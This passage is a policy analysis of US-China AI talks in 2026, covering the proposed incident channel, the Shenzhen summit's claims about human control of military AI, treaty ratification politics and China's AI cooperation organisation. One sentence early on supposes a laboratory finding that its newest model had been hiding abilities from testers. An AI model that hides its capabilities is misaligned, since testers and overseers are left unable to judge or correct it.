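Some have likened the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Bessent had proposed it in New York as a way for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what the two sides would have to tell each other.

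An attack on a power grid by runaway AI agents would surely qualify for an alert, but a laboratory's discovery that its newest model had been hiding abilities from its testers probably would not, though it might be the more important warning. Neither government has promised to stop anything after it gives or receives an alert.

The channel will also work only if someone answers. In August 2022 China suspended several lines of contact between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Six months later, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to cut contact when relations are bad, which is when an AI alert would be most likely to cause a misunderstanding. Both governments seem aware of the problem, since the two militaries agreed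 in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent set out what he wanted from the leaders' next meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would still be talk, but more useful talk, because a conditional treaty needs both countries to agree on how to recognise a dangerous model. They could start working on that without accepting any limits.

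Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both of them thought at least minimal guardrails for AI would be good, but that they had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is some movement from September, when he insisted that existing American law enforcement was enough of a guardrail. Also on 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

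Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also set a much narrower standard, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming drone would violate the first standard but might be allowed under the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it would include an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

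The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. In it, Xi asks for more coordination against AI's security risks and repeats that AI must remain under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Official summaries leave out a great deal, so Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly, but Beijing can still deny that it agreed to anything.

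The leaders could have put the military promise in writing in the joint declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin that day, but they did not. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear war, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. It does not mention AI or repeat the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, which Russia could have joined. It commits the three countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no timetable. Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

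It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the leaders discussed AI there. But neither his remarks to CNBC nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session, a list of participants or any exchange of testing methods. If the leaders' conversation was the promised dialogue, they covered AI in the same hour as tariffs, farm products, Iran and Taiwan.

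### Whether Washington wants a limit

Trump has been blunter than any Chinese official in refusing a negotiated limit on AI. Two days after the Oval Office meeting, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to what he calls the global warming hoax. He also ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

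This is a reasonable argument against giving China American models, but a limit would not require sharing them. Inspectors can check what a data centre is doing without learning how its models work, if the sealed facilities work as designed. A limit would require the United States to stop extending its lead, and Trump objects to that too. But a country that waits until its lead is gone will negotiate from a weaker position and, on Gan's model, when a pause is hardest to sustain.

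The US president's disbelief in the danger is a bigger obstacle. A leader of any country who thinks AI cannot get out of control will see only the drawbacks of a limit. But this is his personal opinion. It could change after a bad enough incident, and his successor may not share it when he leaves office in January 2029.

Other American officials are more interested in talking to China, though not in slowing down. Roytburg contrasts Trump's speech to the United Nations, which rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, with Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal that same week for a formal channel with Beijing. But Bessent also thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The channel is consistent with that policy, because it would help the two countries avoid a misunderstanding without requiring either to slow down.

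The heads of the leading American laboratories have asked for more than the two governments have agreed. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, and Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, writing that no amount of competitive pressure from American rivals "should justify recklessness". On 23 September both men asked the UN Security Council for international rules. Amodei proposed that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

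The AI industry is divided. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about its power. Roytburg observes that only a few rich companies could easily meet the standards that Anthropic and OpenAI want. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Amodei still warns of the danger of China pulling ahead, which gives politicians a reason to ignore the rest of what he says.

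American public opinion could also support a president who signed a limit or one who refused. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The safety question was about rules in general, and people who support those may not support a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into the United States. Opinion may also have shifted since the survey, as ABC News reports that public concern about an AI catastrophe was already growing before the September summit.

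### Whether an American promise would last

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. New START, the last major arms control treaty with Russia, passed with 71 votes in 2010. The treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 in 1999, three years after President Bill Clinton had signed it. The Republicans' losses in the elections of November 2026 don't change this much, because each party is likely to hold enough seats to block a treaty.

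Presidents often avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which takes effect on their own authority. The next president can cancel it the same way, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on offensive missiles. That would be easier than winning 67 votes in the Senate, and the agreement would be harder for a later president to undo than one made on presidential authority alone.

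Trump has described good relations as a personal matter. He told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an agreement with him would last about two years. That need not rule out a deal, since a two-year pause would be longer than most of those in Gan's model.

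### China's organisation and American distrust

China prefers to discuss AI in larger groups. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. (Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, probably because it leaves out China.) Beijing presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

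An organisation with that purpose is more likely to spread advanced AI than to limit it. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls. The chip controls in MIRI's draft treaty would be open to the same complaint.

American officials therefore have some grounds for distrusting the new body, but they also object to global governance of AI in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This administration would also reject an organisation under the UN, which some Chinese policymakers favour, even if Beijing had no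 special role in it.

Bilateral talks are therefore the only forum both governments accept. China has called them an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Any limit would probably have to be negotiated there first, with other countries and the UN involved later.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

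Supporters of the present talks hope modest results will make bolder ones possible. The September summit produced no breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group similarly argued for starting with farm trade because easy successes build trust. Officials who have met ten times also know whom to call, which could save weeks when governments have only months to respond.

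The Cold War offers some encouragement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere that August and agreed on the first limits on missiles in 1972. It is hard to say how much the hotline and test ban contributed to the missile limits, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962 and may have been the real cause of both early steps. The process also took nine years, and AI could go through several generations of models in two.

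The same history supports the worry that small agreements replace larger ones. The 1963 test ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban faded. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. An incident channel could have a similar effect if it let both presidents tell a worried public that they had dealt with AI. Both governments will be tempted to settle for such a channel. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that they want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

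So far, though, the small agreements have not displaced a limit on AGI, because neither government was considering one before making them. Trump refused to slow down both before and after the channel was set up. The better criticism is that most of these steps do not lead towards a limit. Promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions do not restrict training, and the two countries could add to them for years without learning anything about each other's data centres.

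Some steps would be useful for a later limit. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests on the same models, their governments might come to see the danger similarly. Exchanging figures on large data centres would give inspectors a starting point. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is the only such step on the official agenda, and the two governments have announced no result from it. Amodei's sequence puts verification before the alert system, but the two governments have started with the alert system and have not yet discussed verification in public.

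Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, so trade will probably take up most of their time.
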